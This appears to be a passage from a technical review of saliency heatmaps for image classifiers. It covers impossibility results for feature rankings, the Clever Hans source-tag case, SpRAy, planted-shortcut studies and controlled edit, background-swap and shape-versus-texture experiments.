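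Fixing this last fault can make a method subject to the theorem. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) shows that Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for anything that doesn't affect the output. The paper instead applies Integrated Gradients to the locations in a deep feature map, which restores the dummy axiom, completeness and linearity. But the new scores describe the total rise in the class score from an empty feature map to the actual one. If the layers after that map are complicated enough, they can behave like any of the three models, so slightly increasing the activation of a cell with a score of 1 could raise, lower or not affect the class score.

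### Rankings that change with retraining

A more recent impossibility theorem concerns what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, such as the perimeter and the area of a tumour. They prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

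- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" has a different meaning here than in Bilodeau's theorem, where it means that the scores add up to the change in output. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe that theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the theorem limits how much one can infer from its scores.

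The proof's only premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher score and another model gives the second a higher score. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, the models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ make almost the same predictions, and training may produce either one by chance.

Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one of the features first, say perimeter. Because it is stable, it must also put perimeter first for the model that gives area the higher score. But to be faithful to that model, it must put area first, which is a contradiction.

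Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their code contains 305 theorems and lemmas built on 16 axioms. Most of the axioms are needed for further results, such as how lopsided the scores get in particular kinds of model. The central theorem uses none of them and assumes only the Rashomon property. The checking exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. The proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but it doesn't establish whether that property holds for a particular kind of model and a particular pair of features.

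The paper's own data show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted decision tree models on a table of breast tumour measurements. Two columns, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. But "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time, because one is clearly more important. In a set of loan data with correlations of up to 0.86, no pair was unstable. For their order to be unstable, features have to be both correlated and about equally useful, so the paper's summary that no ranking can have all three properties "when features are collinear" is too broad.

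Neural networks were less stable than trees on the tumour data. For the networks, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, against 37% for the trees. To check whether noise in the SHAP estimates caused this, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times with different random samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in that test, so most of the variation came from differences between the trained networks.

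### How far this applies to images

The evidence for images is limited. The only images Caraker and colleagues identify in their test data are 8-by-8-pixel handwritten zeros and ones, which they classified with boosted trees. They found that 572 of the 2,016 pixel pairs were unstable. Their importance scores are also averages over a whole dataset, which suit the columns of a table better than pixel positions. A related problem arises in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), where a reliability axiom about redundant input features has no defined meaning for Grad-CAM++ because that method scores locations in a feature map rather than input features.

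Caraker and colleagues argue that the Rashomon property is almost inevitable for neural networks, because rewiring the inputs to swap two equivalent features gives an equally good model. This argument works for a fully connected network but not for a convolutional one, whose filters depend on which pixels are next to each other. Rearranging the filters cannot undo a swap of two pixels.

A convolutional network can be mirrored, though, by reversing all its filters from left to right, along with the weights of any fully connected layer. The mirrored network treats a flipped photograph as the original treated the unflipped one. If the original recognises faces mainly by the eye on the left of the picture, the mirrored network uses the eye on the right, and both are equally accurate on a balanced set of photographs. The proof then applies to a single photograph of a face, with the two eyes as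 the features, so any fixed ranking of the eyes is wrong for one of the networks.

A reversed ranking hardly matters between neighbouring pixels, because the heatmap looks the same to a viewer, but it does matter between regions with different meanings, such as a husky and the snow behind it. Some evidence suggests that retraining changes maps on this larger scale, though it comes from electrocardiograms instead of photographs. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from deep networks that differed only in their random starting point. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was 0.52. It was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the signal should matter. We can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement comes from networks relying on different things and how much comes from noise in the maps.

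If the networks rely on different things, their heatmaps should differ. A scientist who wants to learn which measurements predict cancer can reasonably require stability, but someone who wants to know what one particular network does cannot. Without that requirement the contradiction disappears, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not affect a single fixed model.

Their solution keeps stability and gives up completeness. They train perhaps 25 models, average the importance scores and report a tie between features whose averages are about equal. The averages describe what a training procedure tends to produce. Suppose 13 of 25 tumour detectors rely on the tumour and 12 on the cross in the corner of the X-ray. The average would show the two as about equally important, and a hospital using one of the detectors still wouldn't know which of the two its detector relies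 on.

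## Do heatmaps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A heatmap can be useful without being fully accurate. If it helps a hospital notice the small cross on its X-rays, the hospital can investigate the cross by other means. The cross is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. Heatmaps became popular for finding shortcuts largely because of a classifier that recognised horses.

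### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that doesn't use a neural network. Both classifiers were very accurate on the test photographs, including those of horses.

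The researchers made heatmaps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tag was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed this, since people rarely look through a whole dataset.

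Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the shortcut suggested by the heatmap. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

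This famous case therefore isn't about a convolutional network. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) later trained a VGG-16 on the same dataset and found high relevance on the tag in a horse picture, but this is a single example. The tag was also easy to spot because it was small, visible and well away from the horse, and the researchers were looking at photographs that contained it.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

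Checking heatmaps one by one takes a long time, and a shortcut may appear in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts many heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. It computes an LRP map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. It then builds the matrix

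L = D − W

where W holds the similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to all the maps. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers that characterise the matrix, indicate how many groups there are. Suppose there are four heatmaps, two with a bright corner and two with a bright animal. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and maps of different kinds 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump after the second one suggests two groups.

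For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The heat was on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the heat is, and it probably separated these two because the tag lands in a different place when photographs of different shapes are shrunk to the same size. The same cue in two places can therefore look like two strategies.

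SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps was bright on the padding. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut. When they changed how they padded the photographs, the network's output changed strongly. This is better evidence than the horse case that heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, although finding it took an automated analysis of many maps.

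Combining many maps can also make a weak shortcut easier to see. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up, across many images, the heat on segments such as eyes. In a test with convolutional networks, a planted watermark began to stand out at a watermarking rate of about 15% in the training data, while the networks still relied on real features too. However, all the test images contained the watermark.

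SpRAy works less well when the shortcut is very strong. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it on small datasets in which a cue almost always occurred with the same class. They found that it worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. If nearly every image of a class contains the cue, few are left to form a second group. A network is also most likely to learn the shortcut in this situation.

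### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Published successes can't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because a shortcut that nobody finds doesn't get into a paper. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts themselves. Their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment, the researchers added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

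A network doesn't necessarily learn a planted cue, so they first checked with what they call the spurious score. They took images that didn't contain the cue and that the network didn't already assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and counted:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

For example, if adding the tag to 200 hand X-rays makes the network assign 180 of them to the tag's class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The score measures reliance on a cue without using a heatmap.

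They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. To compare maps, they used structural similarity (SSIM), treating 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures, plus a variant of the last:

| Measure | Images | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection (K-SSD) | With the cue | Spurious model's map and a map of the cue alone | The map finds the cue |
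| Cause for concern (CCM) | Without the cue | Spurious model's map and normal model's map | The user sees nothing unusual |
| False alarm (FAM) | With the cue | Normal model's map and spurious model's map | The normal model looks faulty |
| False alarm, ground truth (FAM-GT) | With the cue | Normal model's map and a map of the cue alone | The map highlights a cue the model doesn't rely on |

The next table gives some of the results, averaged over five models of each kind.

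| Task and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag: K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag: CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands, tag: FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands, tag: FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, tag: K-SSD | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag: FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
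| Hands, blur: K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

If a user suspects the tag and looks at an X-ray that has one, the maps do highlight it. The stripes gave similar results. Guided backpropagation was best at this, perhaps because it tends to reproduce edges and a tag has many edges.

The maps failed to show the blurred background even when the blur was in the image. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks, although the spurious models relied on the blur so heavily that adding it nearly always changed their prediction. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix appears to give much higher values for the same comparison on hand X-rays.

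Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the cue when it was absent. The CCM figures are less clear. For three of the methods, the spurious and normal models' maps of untagged hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35–0.39, which is weak by the paper's scale, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two normal models might differ just as much, and none of the measures compares two normal models. In any case, a user with only one model has no second map to compare.

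### Bright cues that the model doesn't rely on

The false alarms are a more serious problem. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled a map of the tag alone slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for spurious models (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted in a map therefore couldn't tell whether the model relied on it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether this could also explain the horse story. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't predict the class. The third had no watermarks.

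AUROC measures a network's performance as the chance that it ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so these networks had learned the shortcut. The second group's AUROC stayed at about 0.89 whether or not the watermark predicted the class.

They then computed heatmaps with five methods, including LRP with the settings of the horse study, and calculated

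relative importance = average heat in the watermark's area / average heat in the whole image

For all three groups of networks, this measure was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the measure, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on a predictive or an uninformative watermark explained only 2–3%. The heat was even higher for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

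Some of this heat may be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their output. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks may use them as suppressors, to correct the pixels underneath. But a user can't tell either case from a harmful shortcut by looking at the map.

Clark and colleagues think the maps mainly respond to striking features of the image, such as brightness and sharp edges. To test this, they reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values. This doesn't change what the picture shows, and networks trained on the recoded images performed about as well. But in heatmaps from LRP-ε, a variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the heat in its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for networks that had trained with watermarks.

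The study has two limits. Clark and colleagues removed the signs from the heat before measuring it, but a signed map might separate a watermark that counts towards "dog" from one that pushes the score either way. They also didn't test Grad-CAM. In the horse study, LRP's map for the neural network focused on the horse and rider, so LRP didn't highlight the tag for every model. Still, the new results suggest that the real evidence for the shortcut came from editing the photographs.

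### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive a class score is to a predefined concept. The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the medians.

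| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious models only when they had been warned and were shown TCAV explanations. The heatmaps may have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated it at least as high. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that was undecided about a faulty detector might well use it.

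Participants in this study had to notice the problem and decide how much it mattered. Other studies ask people to predict what a model will do. Adebayo and colleagues cite one in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity measures, which gave nearly the same scores to ideal heatmaps and random noise in an artificial test. The ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly the right things, had a K-SSD of 1.000 and a CCM of 0.991, and the random ones had a K-SSD of 0.965 and a CCM of 0.996.

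Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using Integrated Gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 networks. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

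The experiments used two sets of simple computer-generated images: dSprites, which has flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which has coloured objects in a room. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table also gives the score on the hardest images, which didn't contain the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
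|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always identified the networks with a shortcut, even from maps of images that didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use. Learning the shortcut must have changed the networks in a way that also affected their maps of images without the cue.

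This refutes the idea that a heatmap contains no trace of a shortcut when the cue is absent, but it doesn't show that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted, and half of them had exactly the shortcut it would later have to detect. A harder test would be to train it on squares and stripes, then see whether it detects noise. The images are also much simpler than photographs or X-rays.

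### A missing patch and an empty corner

Two later experiments gave conflicting results on whether Grad-CAM can reveal a cue that is missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep but left the test images unchanged. The network learned to use the square, and often labelled test sheep as cows because the square was missing. In one of these misclassified images, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square had caused the error.

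Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, describes a similar demonstration with the opposite result. A small convolutional network learned to distinguish cats from cars in tiny photographs, with 300 training images per class. Every training image of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network was right for 98% of test images with the square but only 63% without it. A network trained without the square scored 83.5% on images with it and 86.5% on images without it. The table shows how often the brightest point of the heatmap was in that corner.

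| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| With the shortcut | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| With the shortcut | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The corner covers about 2.4% of the image, so these rates are far above chance. Unlike the methods in the watermark study, neither method raised a false alarm by this measure. On clean images, Grad-CAM's brightest point was usually in a corner with no square, which should make a user suspicious. However, Birchfield gives no rate for the unaffected network on clean images, and we would need that rate to be sure that the shortcut caused the 92%.

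In principle, Grad-CAM should have trouble with a missing cue because it multiplies each feature map by a weight. Suppose a network has one feature for the animal and one for the red square:

sheep score = animal + 3 × square

In this example, the cow score is always 2. For a sheep with the square, both features are 1, so the sheep score is 4 and the network classifies the image correctly. Without the square, the sheep score is 1 and the network classifies the image as a cow. The square's feature is now 0, so it adds nothing to the heatmap, however large its weight, and only the animal can be highlighted. The heatmap correctly shows what contributed to the sheep score, but the error came from the square's missing 3 points.

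Grad-CAM can therefore highlight the empty corner only if some feature is still active there. Birchfield's network could have such a feature, though nobody has tested this explanation. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image, so a filter that learned to detect a bright square next to the border might respond to other bright corners too. A small network trained from scratch on 600 images may well have learned such a crude detector. Bacha and George started from a ResNet-18 that had already learned many features from ImageNet, and its square detector may have been more specific.

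The experiments also differ in what they measured. Birchfield counted the brightest points over a whole test set, including correctly classified images. Bacha and George show a single misclassified image and don't state which class score the map explains. A map for "cow" and a map for "sheep" could highlight different regions. The two results are therefore compatible. A missing cue can visibly affect a Grad-CAM map, but we can't rely on it to do so.

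Bacha and George propose looking for the cause in the training images instead. For each training image, they compute the small change to the network's weights that would reduce the error on that image, and compare it with the change that would reduce the error on the test image. The more closely the two changes point in the same or opposite directions, the more the training image matters for the prediction. A gradient map of this alignment shows which of the training image's pixels are responsible. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

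In a larger test with dogs, ships and cars, they varied the share of dog training images that had a patch. The more the networks relied on the patch, the more of the heat fell on it. But they computed these maps for test images of ships with the patch added, so this test doesn't measure how well the method works when the patch is missing.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap only shows where the important pixels are. It doesn't show which of their properties the network used. The formula for Grad-CAM makes this clear, because it adds up all the feature maps at each location. Suppose one network recognises huskies by the white colour of the snow and another by its texture:

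| Contribution at one cell of the background | White colour | Snow texture | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The heatmaps are identical, but the networks will fail in different situations. The first might mistake a dog on a white carpet for a husky, and the second might not.

This also partly explains the difficulty with the blurred background. A faithful map would highlight the background, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network was using the scenery when it was using the blur. If the shortcut affects the object, the map may look reassuring. A tumour detector that relies on the grain of one hospital's scanner could highlight the tumour because the grain is visible there.

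Some shortcuts don't have a location. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on similar images but fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. The researchers divided the heat between hue, lightness and saturation, so the maps could have revealed a reliance on lightness. But for four of the five methods, lightness got a similar share whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Its share depended mostly on how bright the test image was. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcuts linked to demographic bias can also be diffuse or hard to tie to one region.

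One remedy is to keep the features separate instead of adding them up. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) does this with a version of LRP that passes the score back through only selected feature maps. This gives one heatmap per feature and example images that help a person guess what the feature detects. In the husky example, the two networks would then have different heatmaps. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) separates groups of features and identified images affected by a shortcut with an AUROC of 0.909.

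SpRAy can also use maps from deeper layers, where different properties of the same region are often easier to separate. In Delzer and Bender's example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy sorted the zeros into those the network recognised by colour and those it recognised by shape.

These methods still need a person to interpret each feature or group, and the person may guess wrong. If a feature's example images all show snow, it might detect whiteness, texture or cold-looking light. To find out which one the network relies on, someone has to change one in the image while leaving the others alone.

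## How can reliance be tested without trusting the heatmap?

An ordinary controlled experiment can test reliance without a heatmap. Researchers choose a cue that the network might be using, edit only that cue in many images, and record how the network's output changes. They then repeat this with a control edit, which alters the image about as much but doesn't touch the cue, because a network may react to any alteration.

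Suppose a hospital suspects that its tumour detector relies on the small cross. It collects 200 X-rays with neither a tumour nor a cross, which the detector labels as healthy, and 200 with both, which the detector labels as tumours.

| Edit | X-rays tested | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a cross to healthy X-rays | 200 | 150 |
| Control: add a circle of the same size and brightness in the same place | 200 | 10 |
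| Paint over the cross on tumour X-rays | 200 | 60 |
| Control: paint over an equally large patch in another corner | 200 | 6 |

effect = share of labels that change with the cue edit − share that change with the control edit

Adding the cross changes the result by 75% − 5% = 70 percentage points. Removing it changes the result by 30% − 3% = 27 points. The second effect is probably smaller because the detector often has enough other evidence when the picture contains a real tumour. The hospital needs both numbers because adding the cross tests sufficiency and removing it tests dependence. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for planted cues is the share measured with the cue added, which is 75% here.

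The control edit also helps identify the cue. If the circle had changed 140 labels, the detector would be relying on any bright mark in that corner rather than on crosses in particular.

### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested models' reliance on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from photographs of a random class, and others, used as a control, came from different photographs of the same class. Both versions have rough edges around the object and faint traces of the old background, but in the control the new background still fits the object's class.

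background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The ImageNet network's accuracy fell by 20 points with misleading backgrounds, but it also fell by 14 points in the control, where the new background fitted the class. Much of the 20-point fall therefore probably came from cutting and pasting. Comparing the two results may also underestimate the network's reliance on backgrounds. If a network uses the match between an object and its particular surroundings, such as the lighting, both versions destroy that match.

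The gap was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of the difference.

They also report that their networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure is less reliable than the gap because it has no control. It counts every image that a network classified correctly with its original background but not with a random one, even if the rough edges caused the mistake. They report that 87.5% of objects could be misclassified as the background's class in the worst case, where someone searches for the most misleading background for each object.

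Removing an object completely is harder than replacing its background. Xiao and colleagues avoided image generators because a generator filling a hole in a flower might add an insect. They filled the object's box with a repeated strip of background, but the size of the box still revealed the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified 23% of these background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

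Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch between object and background by degrees. They measured how similar two classes are from the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights u for each class:

distance(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ × ‖uⱼ‖)

The researchers measured how similar objects were by averaging standardised distances over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object, and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Every model became less accurate as the pasted object became less similar to the original. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size, its position and the visible seam around it. Pasting alone can't easily explain the decline,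 because every image in the comparison contains a pasted object.

The trend depends on how one measures distance. The curves had different shapes when Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts or a language model's text representations. Contrary to the average trend, accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings.

### Running the model repeatedly

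Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, also works for cues that vary in strength. For example, the hospital could fade the cross in steps to see whether a faint cross has the same effect as a bold one.

The number of images needed depends on the precision required. To estimate the share of labels that an edit changes to within e, with 95% confidence, one needs about

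n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/e)²

images, where p is the true share. The worst case is p = 0.5, which requires about 385 images for a margin of 5 percentage points. Running the network before and after the edit then takes 770 runs.

Testing cues one at a time can still mislead. Suppose, in another invented example, that X-rays with a cross also tend to be darker. The hospital creates all four combinations from the same healthy X-rays and records the average tumour probability:

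| | Normal brightness | Darker |
|---|---|---|
| No cross | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cross | 0.15 | 0.80 |

If the hospital starts with normal X-rays, adding the cross alone or darkening the image alone raises the probability by only 0.05, so neither seems to matter. If it starts with dark X-rays that have a cross, undoing either change lowers the probability by 0.65, so both seem crucial. Only the full table shows that the detector responds to the combination. Two cues require four versions of each image, but ten cues would require 1,024, so researchers have to choose which combinations to test.

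### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set two cues against each other in the same image. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks had to choose from 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

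shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Training a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling classes apart, raised its shape bias to 81%. Convolutional networks therefore don't inevitably prefer texture.

The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 200 shape answers and 800 texture answers has a shape bias of 20%, and so does one that gives 20 and 80, although the second network's answers match neither cue in more than 90% of the images.

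Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections. The texture pictures also contained colour and small pieces of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, giving it more space in the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) similarly reports that some of the images don't cleanly separate texture from shape.

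A more basic problem is that putting cues in conflict shows which one a network follows, but reliance concerns what happens when a cue is removed. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also makes this distinction. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They cut images into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt large-scale or local shape, smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture, and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

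| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, but their edits were not equally strong. By their measurements, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the smoothing had also left only about 18% of the texture, so comparing 80% with 28% doesn't settle which cue matters more.

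Comparing how different networks and people perform on the same edit is safer. Shuffling small tiles of an image reduced accuracy much more for the basic ResNet-50 than for people or for the same architecture with modern training. Even then, the sharp boundaries between tiles may lower a network's accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues note that some training recipes include edits similar to those in the test.

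The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still recognise most objects when texture is weakened, just as a network that needs only one of two dogs can lose either one. Reliance also varies with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, the networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

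### Patients and hospitals without the cue

Some cues are hard to edit, but researchers may be able to find real images in which the cue is absent or misleading. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on markers in chest X-rays. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the detector could do well by recognising the hospital. Such a detector would probably do worse on X-rays from a new hospital.

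*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks had learned shortcuts, including text markers and the labels for the left and right sides of the body.

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is good evidence that a detector isn't ready for use there, but weaker evidence about the cause. The new hospital may have different scanners, older patients or milder cases. Testing whether the markers are responsible requires covering or swapping them on X-rays from the same hospital and comparing the result with a control edit.

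Within a single dataset, researchers can divide the images into four groups by label and cue, then compare a network's accuracy on each group. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* does this for networks trained on data in which a cue strongly predicted the label, and for control networks trained on roughly balanced data. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between ResNet-50 accuracy on the best and worst groups.

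| Task | Cue | Skewed training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird (Waterbirds) | Background | 24 | 3 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 28 | 5 |
| Fluid around the lungs (CheXpert) | Sex | 41 | 12 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Which medical centres the image came from | 40 | 28 |

Skewed training accounts for most of the gap for birds, hair and lungs. For tumour tissue, a large gap remained after balanced training, so a shortcut created by the skew doesn't explain all 40 points. Perhaps the tissue images from some centres are harder to classify.

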